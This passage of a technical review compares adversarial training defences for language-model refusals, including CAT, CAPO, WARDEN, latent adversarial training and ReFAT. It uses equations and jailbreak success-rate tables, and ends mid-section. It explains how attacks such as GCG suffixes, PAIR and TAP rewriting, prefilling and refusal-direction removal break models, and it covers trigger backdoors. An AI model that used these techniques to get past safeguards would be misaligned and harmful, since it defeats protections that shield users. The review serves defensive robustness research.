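CAPO instead uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), where the reward of an answer is the probability that it is preferred to a randomly drawn answer. Suppose the drawn answer is y or ŷ with equal chance, y is always preferred to ŷ, and an answer compared with itself is preferred half the time. Then y is preferred with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, and ŷ with probability ¼. The rewards differ by ½, so βh = ½ and the best margin is h = 1/(2β). IPO penalises the squared distance from this value, so it penalises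 a margin that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount.

To make the method adversarial, CAPO applies the perturbation to the model in training but leaves the original model's input alone:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h_\delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right],\qquad h_\delta=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

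The paper has a minus sign in front of the expectation. That sign is correct for DPO, where the trainer maximises log σ(βh) by minimising its negative. With the squared loss, it would push the model as far from the target as possible.

Xhonneux and colleagues used β = 0.25 for Gemma, which sets the target margin at 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2 nats. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and 2 nats correspond to a probability ratio of $e^2$, or about 7.4. (For Phi-3-mini, the paper's table gives 0.25 but its text gives 0.5, which would halve the margin.) This looks like a modest demand, but most of the work lies in undoing the attack. Suppose that the original model, reading the plain request, gives the refusal a log-probability of −3 and the harmful answer −12, a lead of 9 nats for the refusal. Under attack the values become −9 and −4. Then

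$$h_\delta=(-9+3)-(-4+12)=-14$$

and the loss is (−14 − 2)² = 256. It reaches zero only when the refusal leads by 11 nats *under attack*, made up of the original 9 and the extra 2.

When the same loss is applied without an attack, the model and its reference start out identical and receive the same input. The margin therefore begins at 0 and the loss at only 4. Xhonneux and colleagues ran this control and found no gain in robustness, so the protection comes from the attack rather than the extra fine-tuning. The success rate of GCG fell by 2.5 percentage points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 for Phi-3-mini, in each case a change of one request out of 40.

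They left the reference unperturbed because perturbing it made DPO training unstable. They argue that the original model's response to the plain request is roughly the desired behaviour. That is reasonable for a model that usually refuses, but if the original model favours the harmful answer by 10 nats, a model that meets the target still favours it by 8. CAPO should therefore work less well on models with weak safety training. CAT should not have this problem, because its losses do not depend on how the original model behaved.

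The choice of β also affects usefulness. On Gemma, lowering β from 0.5 towards 0 made the GCG attack much harder, raising the loss on the harmful target after the attack from 0.8 to 6.1. But it reduced the MMLU score from about 0.38 to 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four options.

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that CAPO can do without harmless data because its loss keeps the model close to the original, but the loss does this only loosely. It is computed only on harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how the answers to harmless ones have changed. Even on harmful requests, it fixes only the difference between two log-ratios, so the model can reach the target by making both answers less likely, provided that the harmful one falls further. Experiments are needed to check whether a CAPO model stays useful.

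### Anchoring harmless answers to the original model

CAT's utility loss teaches the model to imitate UltraChat, and so pulls it away from its original answers even when they were equally good. Xhonneux and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, noting that the utility data may shift the model's predictions on unrelated tasks.

Hu and colleagues replaced this loss with a KL penalty, in both DAT and the CAT model that they trained for comparison:

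$$\mathcal{L}_{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_u}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point in a harmless answer. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the UltraChat answer contains the second. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the ordinary utility loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51. The KL penalty rises from 0 to 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18, because the model's probabilities have moved away from the original ones.

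The penalty requires the original model's probabilities for every harmless example. With LoRA, the program can get these by switching off the added matrices, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model. Hu and colleagues took the penalty from work on hidden-layer attacks, where it had helped models stay useful. Based on preliminary experiments, they added it and removed the cut-offs at the same time, so their published results don't show how much each change contributed. A model they label CAT differs from the original CAT in both its training objective and the strength of its attack.

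### WARDEN: more weight for the hardest examples

All of these objectives take a plain average over the harmful examples in a batch, so each example has the same weight even if the model already withstands the attack on it. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace this average with one that gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the embedding attack unchanged and can be added to CAT, CAPO or MIXAT.

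Let a batch contain B examples with losses $L_1,\ldots,L_B$. An imaginary opponent chooses weights $q_i$ that add up to 1 and tries to make the weighted loss as large as possible. Without a limit, the opponent would put all the weight on the worst example. WARDEN therefore requires that the KL divergence between q and equal weights, $\sum_i q_i\log(Bq_i)$, stay below a radius r. (The paper calls this radius ε, but it has nothing to do with the radius of the embedding attack.) It also subtracts κ times the same divergence, for numerical stability:

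$$\max_{q:\,KL(q)\le r}\;\sum_i q_iL_i-\kappa\,KL(q)$$

To handle the limit, one introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on divergence, and writes τ = λ + κ. The opponent then maximises $\lambda r+\sum_i q_iL_i-\tau\,KL(q)$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero, while keeping the sum of the weights at 1, gives

$$q_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

Substituting these weights back leaves the log-sum-exp form that WARDEN minimises over both θ and λ:

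$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\right)$$

The gradient of this objective with respect to the model's parameters is $\sum_i q_i\nabla L_i$, so training proceeds as usual except that example i has weight $q_i$ instead of 1/B. A large λ makes these weights nearly equal, while a small λ puts most of the weight on the example with the highest loss.

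In a batch of three examples with losses of 1, 2 and 4, the plain average is 2.33 and each example has a weight of 33%. With τ = 5 the weights become 25%, 30% and 45%, and with τ = 1 they become 4%, 11% and 84%. Zhang and colleagues set both r and κ to 0.1 in one of their main runs, CAPO on Mistral-7B. With these values, the best λ for the example batch is about 2.73, which makes τ about 2.83. The weights are then 19%, 27% and 54%, so the hardest example has the most influence on the update but the others still contribute. The divergence of these weights from equal weights is exactly 0.1.

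WARDEN can either learn λ gradually along with the model, starting from 5, or solve for the best value at every update. Solving is quick because the objective is convex in λ, so a one-dimensional search will find the minimum. It also adapts λ to the scale of the losses, which changes a great deal during training. With CAPO on Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate was 53.6% when λ was fixed at 5, about 37% when it was learned, and about 21% when it was solved for. CAPO without any reweighting had a rate of 44%, which was better than with λ fixed. The radius r also needs tuning, since values well above 0.1 made the model less robust.

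Zhang and colleagues repeat the stray minus sign when they restate the CAPO loss. In WARDEN it would do additional damage, because examples that had already met their target would have a loss of zero, the highest possible, and the method would give these easiest examples the most weight. The reported gains make it unlikely that the training code contains this error.

The table shows the main results. The attack success rate is an average over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, and two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. The last columns show the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered. Zhang and colleagues retrained the CAT and CAPO baselines.

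| Model and base method | ASR, base | ASR, λ learned | ASR, λ solved | Harmless answered, base | Harmless answered, λ learned | Harmless answered, λ solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 3.88% | 6.25% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62% | 19.75% | 12.13% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10% | 5.62% | 5.75% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12% | 38.63% | 20.63% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
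| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.63% | 7.75% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.25% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The clearest success is CAPO on Mistral-7B, where solving for λ cut the average attack success rate from 44.12% to 20.63% with hardly any change in harmless answers. The baselines also fit the worry about CAPO's reference model. Before any adversarial training, Mistral-7B complied with 80% of plain harmful requests and Llama 2 with 2.5%. After CAPO, the average attack success rate was 44% for Mistral-7B and 0% for Llama 2. Ordinary CAT, without WARDEN, brought Mistral-7B down to 10%, about half the rate of even the improved CAPO model.

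Some of the other gains are worth less than they appear, because a model that refuses more harmless requests will also refuse more attacks. On Llama 3 8B, CAT with a learned λ resisted every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues present this as the main exception, but CAPO on Zephyr-7B had a larger drop. The share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, while the attack success rate fell from 22.62% to 12.13%.

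The improvements to CAT are also small compared with the variation between training runs. The average attack success rate was 1.25% for the public CAT version of Llama 3 8B and 6.25% for the retrained copy. Under GCG alone, the rates were 2.5% and 22.5%. With λ solved, WARDEN's rate was 4.5%, lower than the retrained copy's but higher than the public model's, although the public model answered only 85% of the harmless requests. Adding WARDEN to MIXAT lowered the rate from 1.25% to 0% on Zephyr-7B and from 3.125% to 1.25% on Llama 3 8B. The difference on Zephyr-7B amounts to one plain request and a few human-written jailbreaks, and the difference on Llama 3 8B to three requests under GCG.

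## Perturbing hidden layers instead of input embeddings

CAT and CAPO perturb only the vectors that enter the first layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same projected gradient steps to the model's activations, the numbers its hidden layers compute from the prompt.

### Where the perturbation goes

For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and every layer l adds two terms to it:

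$$h^{(l)}=h^{(l-1)}+a^{(l)}+m^{(l)}$$

The term a comes from the attention mechanism, which brings in information from other tokens, and m comes from a small network that processes each token separately. LAT splits the model at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns the prompt x into activations, and the second part, g, turns them into probabilities for the answer. The attack adds a perturbation δ to the activations, so the model computes g(f(x) + δ). An embedding attack is the special case in which the split comes before the first layer.

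*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues for perturbing hidden layers. A trainer can't search all the prompts that might cause a failure. But a model's representations of its input become more compressed and abstract layer by layer, so a harmful concept that many prompts can express may correspond to a few directions in a hidden layer. Shifting the hidden state along those directions might trigger the failure without any of the prompts. Training against such shifts could then protect the model from attacks that nobody had foreseen.

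A layer can't produce every possible vector, so a perturbed activation may not correspond to any prompt. The model would then learn to withstand a state that never occurs in use. Casper and colleagues see some advantage in this, because an attack that isn't tied to real inputs can cover failures for which developers have no examples. They also limit the problem by clipping the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch.

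The perturbation radius ε is also harder to choose at a hidden layer. At the input, a trainer can compare ε with the distances between token embeddings, but a hidden layer has no fixed set of vectors to compare it with. Casper and colleagues found the perturbation size hard to interpret or to select in a principled way. Rescaling the distances to account for differences between neurons did not clearly change their results.

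### The untargeted version

Casper and colleagues use an untargeted attack, like the classical attack on image classifiers. Their training objective is the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, with δ added to f(x) instead of x. To test LAT, they planted trojans, or backdoors, in three models. A trojan is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave in a way its attacker chose. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data that contained none of the triggers, using LAT, adversarial training at the input, or random noise in the hidden layer.

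The first model was an image classifier, where PGD on the input changes pixels and produces an image an attacker could actually send. Training on these images made most of the classifiers more vulnerable to 18 other kinds of image attack. LAT gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under those attacks. Robustness to perturbed pixels therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks, even when an attacker could send the perturbed input.

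The language results were weaker. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT improved the overall trade-off between ordinary and robust performance by only about 1% more than embedding-space training did. On Llama 2 7B Chat, LAT at layer 4 removed trojans better than embedding-space training with one dataset and worse with another. Every method, including random noise, strengthened a trojan under some settings. Casper and colleagues ran no jailbreak tests, so their experiments support LAT as a general technique but provide little evidence about refusals.

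### Aiming at a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. Writing y for the refusal and ŷ for the harmful answer, the attack looks for the δ that minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid f(x)+\delta)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

The attack therefore raises the probability of the harmful answer, as CAT's attack does, but also lowers the probability of the refusal. The model then trains on the same two terms with y and ŷ swapped, plus a loss on harmless requests without any perturbation. This last loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for Llama 2, and the KL penalty that Hu and colleagues later adopted for Llama 3.

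The away term is R2D2's −log(1 − p), which Xhonneux and colleagues could not get to work with embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues evidently could, since their embedding-trained Llama 2 was robust and useful. Their training data also differed, using varied refusals written by Llama 2 instead of one fixed sentence.

For jailbreaks, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own radius, and only at the prompt's tokens. They chose the radius by trying several values. Two later studies show how widely the settings vary:

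| Study | Layers perturbed | Radius (L2) | PGD steps | Step size setting | Model updates per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) | embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6.0 | 16 | 0.001 | 4 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), Ministral-8B | 7, 16, 25, 32 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.001 | 2 |

Both studies reuse each perturbation for several updates, which saves computation, but the later updates use a perturbation computed against a slightly older version of the model. The radius may not limit the attack, as with CAT on Zephyr-7B. Eight signed steps of 0.001 would move an activation of 4,096 numbers by at most 0.51, well below a per-token limit of 2.0.

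### What targeted LAT added

The direct comparison with embedding-space training used Llama 2 7B Chat. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one version with embedding attacks and another with embedding and hidden-layer attacks together. The combined version was the most robust on average, for about the same number of passes through the network. But it had little room to improve on the embedding version, which had already reduced success rates to these levels:

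| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Original model | Embedding-space training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request repeatedly) | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 27.7% | 4.3% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| Many-shot (example dialogues fill the prompt) with GCG | 20.8% | 0.0% |

Hidden-layer attacks could therefore lower any of these rates by at most a few percentage points. They also reduced the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, from 0.622 to 0.586, but slightly raised the share of harmless requests answered, from 94.4% to 96.2%.

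On Llama 3 8B, the combined training reduced PAIR's success rate to 3.3%, compared with 14.3% for refusal training without attacks. GCG's success rate was 0.9%, compared with 3.9%. This experiment had no version with embedding attacks alone, so it can't show which layers were responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues still got the resulting model to explain how to make a petrol bomb by presenting the request as a question about school history.

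They also tried an untargeted attack on Llama 3 that only made the refusal less likely. The model trained against it did about as well as the model trained against the targeted attack, or slightly worse, under most attacks, but much worse under prefilling and GCG. Both depend on a compliant opening, which only the targeted attack aims for.

The backdoor experiments gave larger gains. Five models had learned to answer harmfully whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned them with DPO towards harmless answers, with and without attacks on layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, and never showed them the keyword. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For four of the models, the score with the keyword present was between −12.9 and −4.6 before training. DPO alone raised it to between −8.7 and −1.3, and DPO with the attacks raised it to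 between 0.0 and 2.8.

On the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger, while DPO with LAT and approximate guesses at the keyword raised the score to 2.4. MMLU scores fell by less than one percentage point in nearly every case, though one model trained with guessed keywords lost more than two. These are strong results for LAT, but the comparison was with plain DPO, so they do not show that embedding attacks would have failed.

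Sheshadri and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on unlearning, which is training to remove particular knowledge. In one experiment, they tried to make Zephyr-7B forget hazardous biology, on which it answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly. A standard method reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they then retrained the models repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten text, the scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across their tests of this kind, retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it, so LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but did not remove most of it.

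In another experiment, Llama 2 was trained to forget the Harry Potter books. When the prompt included a summary of the series, LAT lowered a score of the model's familiarity with the books from 0.116 to 0.039. LAT also lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points.

### Removing the refusal direction

Both forms of LAT still need a gradient search for every batch. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced that search with a fixed operation. Their method, ReFAT, builds on an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in activation space. To find it, one averages the activations at the last token of many harmful requests and subtracts the average for harmless ones:

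$$r^{(l)}=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\,h^{(l)}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\,h^{(l)}$$

Suppose harmful requests average 5 along this direction and harmless ones average 1, so r has length 4. ReFAT's training formula subtracts r from the activations of each harmful request. A request with a value of 6 moves to 2, where it looks almost harmless, and the model has to learn to refuse it anyway.

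Yu and colleagues chose this perturbation because real jailbreaks appear to do something similar. In three models, GCG, PAIR and two other kinds of attack all shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction to r. More convincingly, when Yu and colleagues reset the activations of successful jailbreak prompts along r to the level usual for harmful prompts, most of the attacks stopped working, and the models' general ability hardly changed.

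Their claim that removing r approximates the *worst* perturbation has weaker support. They compared r with 99 random directions of the same length and found that r from the last few layers did nearly the most damage. Random directions are a weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions, as Miyato and colleagues had already seen with embeddings. Comparing r with perturbations from a gradient search would have tested the claim properly.

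ReFAT recomputes r every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It removes r in roughly the last three quarters of the layers, on a random half of the training steps. It uses no away loss, so it needs no harmful answers. Each update takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT.

The table gives success rates from the same study, averaged over three automated judges. The last column covers an attack that removes the refusal direction, which requires access to the model's internals.

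| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 9.06% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B, CAT | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.75% | 18.8% |

ReFAT matches the methods that need more compute against GCG and does better against PAIR. Its large advantage in the last column is less surprising, since it trains on nearly the same attack. The column still shows that CAT and LAT leave much of a model's refusal behaviour dependent on one direction, which anyone running an open model can exploit.

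Because ReFAT skips the search, it cannot find weaknesses in directions other than r. Yu and colleagues saw this in GCG prompts that still worked on their Llama 3 model. Some made the model answer in Italian or very colloquial English, unlike the instructions used to compute r. They suggest computing r from more varied text, which might help with those cases but would still cover only one direction at a time.

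### Later comparisons with CAT

In the 2024 results, LAT looked at least as good as embedding-space training. *MIXAT* reported less favourable results for LAT in 2025, after retraining models with both methods' public code and attacking them with 40 harmful requests. ARC-Easy, in the last column, is a set of school science questions.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
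| Zephyr-7B, no defence | 85.0% | 97.5% | 81.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 12.5% | 55.0% | 78.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, LAT with KL penalty | 45.0% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, LAT with ordinary fine-tuning | 20.0% | 27.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 47.5% | 67.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT (released model) | 0.0% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT (retrained) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 57.9% |
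| Qwen2.5 14B, no defence | 70.0% | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 5.0% | 72.5% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LAT | 27.5% | 42.5% | 81.8% |

The released LAT model was much more robust than any that Dékány and colleagues could produce with the same code. On Zephyr-7B, they found that settings that increased robustness quickly damaged the model, and one version scored little better than guessing on the science questions. Sheshadri and colleagues had themselves warned that LAT is hard to tune.

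Among the retrained models, CAT was consistently better against GCG. LAT was better against PAIR on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, where CAT gave little or no protection. This fits the argument from abstract concepts, which predicts that hidden-layer attacks help more with rewritten requests. But Yu and colleagues found the opposite on Llama 3, with CAT ahead against PAIR and the released LAT model ahead against GCG. They trained CAT on different data, and their CAT model resisted PAIR far better than the one in *MIXAT*. The choice of layer may therefore matter less than the training data and tuning.

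*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better balance of robustness and computation for a lightweight form of LAT, but only on language models that classify text. Whether this improvement carries over to models that write open-ended answers is still unknown.

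## Measured resistance to jailbreaks

Every group that has tested CAT or CAPO found that it usually makes a model much harder to break with an optimised suffix. For attacks that reword the request, success rates against CAT models range from under 10% to 80%, partly because the groups ran their attacks differently. A success rate therefore means little without the details of the test.

### The first results

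Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on the first 40 harmful requests in HarmBench's test set, because attacking the whole set would have taken too much computation. They used three main attacks. GCG optimises a suffix added to the request, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and AutoDAN applies a genetic algorithm to whole jailbreak prompts, repeatedly recombining and altering the most successful ones. To judge whether each attack had worked, they used HarmBench's classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful answers.

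The study covered five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The table gives success rates for the R2D2 model and four of these five. The fifth, Llama 2 7B, appears in the independent tests below.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
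| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

CAT cut GCG's success rate to 5% on three models and to 17.5% on Mistral-7B, although its training used perturbed embeddings and no adversarial suffixes. AutoDAN's success rate fell to almost zero. CAT was less effective against PAIR, whose success rate did not change on Phi-3-mini and fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B.

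Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack, and the paper bases its claim of "up to 100%" robustness on this result. Both CAPO models in the table are small, and Phi-3-mini was already the hardest of the four to break with GCG. When Zhang and colleagues later applied CAPO to Mistral-7B, attacks still succeeded 44% of the time on average.

One version of the paper labels the trained model in the Zephyr row as CAPO, which is almost certainly a mistake. The text attributes the 10% under PAIR to CAT, and an earlier version, which lists a CAT run for Zephyr but no CAPO run, has the same figure.

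After CAPO, GCG broke 21 fewer requests on Gemma and 10 fewer on Phi-3-mini. A control run without an attack changed each count by only one, so extra fine-tuning alone does not explain the gains. The control was run only for CAPO and tested only against GCG, so it can't show how much of CAT's resistance to other attacks comes from its refusal examples alone.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, one tailored to the target model. Such attacks had earlier succeeded almost every time against widely used models. The paper gives a success rate before adversarial training only for Phi-3-mini, so the results can't show how much the training helped the other models.

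### Independent training runs

Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT as a baseline for their variant, ER-CAT. They tested on 100 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful instructions. They submitted each jailbreak prompt five times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance variation between answers.

Four of their six attacks add a suffix to the request: GCG, BEAST, GCQ, and a method called AutoDAN that shares only its name with the genetic algorithm above. DeepInception places the request inside a fixed role-play story, and PAIR rewrites the request. Each table cell gives the average success rate before and after CAT, in per cent.

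| Model | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | AutoDAN (suffix) | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 81.8 → 14.4 | 75.0 → 4.6 | 14.8 → 0.4 | 39.8 → 5.8 | 64.4 → 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 65.8 → 5.0 | 69.8 → 3.2 | 43.0 → 0.8 | 49.8 → 1.0 | 56.0 → 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 18.2 → 17.2 | 5.6 → 8.0 | 7.2 → 4.0 | 30.8 → 8.0 | 24.2 → 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 20.8 → 4.4 | 6.0 → 0.0 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 37.6 → 0.0 | 41.8 → 5.0 |
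| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 71.6 → 21.2 | 59.8 → 17.8 | 15.6 → 0.0 | 58.5 → 0.2 | 46.2 → 15.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 37.2 → 11.2 | 10.6 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 0.2 | 15.4 → 0.2 | 21.0 → 4.4 |

The attacks' success rate fell in 35 of the 36 comparisons, which strongly supports the claim that training on embeddings protects against text attacks. The size of the drop varied widely. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%. On Llama 2, GCG's rate fell only from 41.0% to 23.6%, BEAST's hardly changed, and GCQ's rose slightly after training.

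These results look much better than the original ones for PAIR, especially on Mistral-7B, where its success rate after training was 12.2% instead of 77.5%. But Fu and Wang used a later version of Mistral-7B, a looser form of CAT's losses, and 60 training updates instead of 780. They also wrote their own versions of all six attacks. Their PAIR was probably weaker, since it succeeded on 56% of requests against Mistral-7B before adversarial training, compared with 90% in the original study. Their trained Mistral model had also lost most of its quality on ordinary questions, so it may have failed to produce useful harmful answers even when it complied.

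The GCG attack also tested only 64 candidate swaps at each step, instead of the usual 512. This affects the success rates both before and after training, so the improvement is still informative, but the 3% to 24% that remained after training could be higher with a full-strength search.

Averaging over five tries also understates the practical risk, because an attacker can resubmit the same prompt and needs only one harmful answer. When Fu and Wang counted a request as broken if any of the five tries succeeded, GCG's success rate against the CAT version of Vicuna more than doubled, from 12.6% to 31%. If every prompt had the same 12.6% chance on each independent try, the rate would have been about 49%, so the successes were concentrated on certain prompts.

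### Trying several attacks on each request

Attackers can also switch methods when one fails. Dékány and colleagues measured this in an audit of earlier defences, which they published alongside their own method, MIXAT. Their at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR) is the share of requests that at least one attack in a set can break. If $s_{i,a}$ is 1 when attack a succeeds on request i and 0 when it fails, then over n requests

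$$\text{ALO-ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a}\, s_{i,a}$$

Suppose PAIR breaks 16 of 40 requests and GCG breaks 6, including 4 that PAIR also breaks. Their average success rate is 27.5%, but together they break 18 requests, so the ALO-ASR is 45%.

The audit used 40 HarmBench requests and seven ways of asking: the plain request, human-written jailbreaks, GCG, the genetic AutoDAN, PAIR, PAP and TAP. PAP rewords the request using a persuasion technique from a fixed list. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting at once and dropping the weak ones. Before adversarial training, the ALO-ASR was 90% for Llama 3 8B and 100% for every other model.

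| Model and training | Human-written jailbreaks | PAP | TAP | ALO-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 45% | 65% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT (released model) | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT (retrained) | 0% | 25% | 27.5% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, LAT with KL penalty | 80% | 62.5% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, LAT with ordinary fine-tuning | 15% | 30% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 32.5% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
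| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 5% | 30% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT (released model) | 25% | 22.5% | 10% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT (retrained) | 52.5% | 30% | 20% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAT | 5% | 37.5% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 2.5% | 30% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LAT | 2.5% | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, CAT | 0% | 27.5% | 40% | 82.5% |

Someone who tries all seven attacks can therefore still jailbreak a CAT model on at least two thirds of these requests. On Llama 3 8B, CAT lowered the ALO-ASR from 90% to 82.5%, a difference of three requests. The models trained with R2D2 and LAT have different weak points, but only the released LAT version of Llama 3 had an ALO-ASR below 50%.

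CAT works very well against attacks that leave the request intact and add text around it, but much less well when another language model rewrites the request, as in PAP, TAP and PAIR. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 82.5% of requests to the original Llama 3 8B and on all requests to the other original models. After CAT, they succeeded on 5% or fewer for every model except Mistral-7B. BEAST's success rate on Zephyr fell from 87.5% to zero. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers fell from 94% to zero.

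The choice of attacks therefore largely determines how robust a CAT model appears. Zhang and colleagues tested the released CAT version of Zephyr with plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, which succeeded 5% of the time on average. The audit's ALO-ASR for the same model was 70%. The two numbers are compatible because Zhang and colleagues used none of the three rewriting attacks.

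Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could work directly on the trained model. Against the retrained CAT version of Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 55% of requests with prompts written for that model and on 15% with prompts written for the original Zephyr. For GCG, the rates were 12.5% and 2.5%. A test that reuses prompts from an older model will therefore overstate the training's benefit.

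The audit normally trained and tested models with weights compressed to 4 bits, as Xhonneux and colleagues had done in training. This compression may make CAT look more robust than it would be otherwise. When Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with CAT and tested it, doing both without compression, its ALO-ASR was 90% instead of 67.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance may account for some of the gap.

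The researchers who ran the audit had a rival method to promote, as did Fu and Wang and Zhang and colleagues, and researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than a new method. But the audit used public code and, for some models, weights that the original developers had released. Its results on Mistral-7B are also close to those of the original study. PAIR's success rate fell from 95% to 80% in the audit and from 90% to 77.5% in the original.

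The largest model trained with CAT or CAPO in these four studies is a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which was trained with CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues left models of 70 billion weights and above to later work because they lacked the computing power. The four studies tested small and medium-sized open models, and none contains a statement from a developer that it uses either method in a deployed model.

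### Why PAIR's results differ for the same Zephyr model

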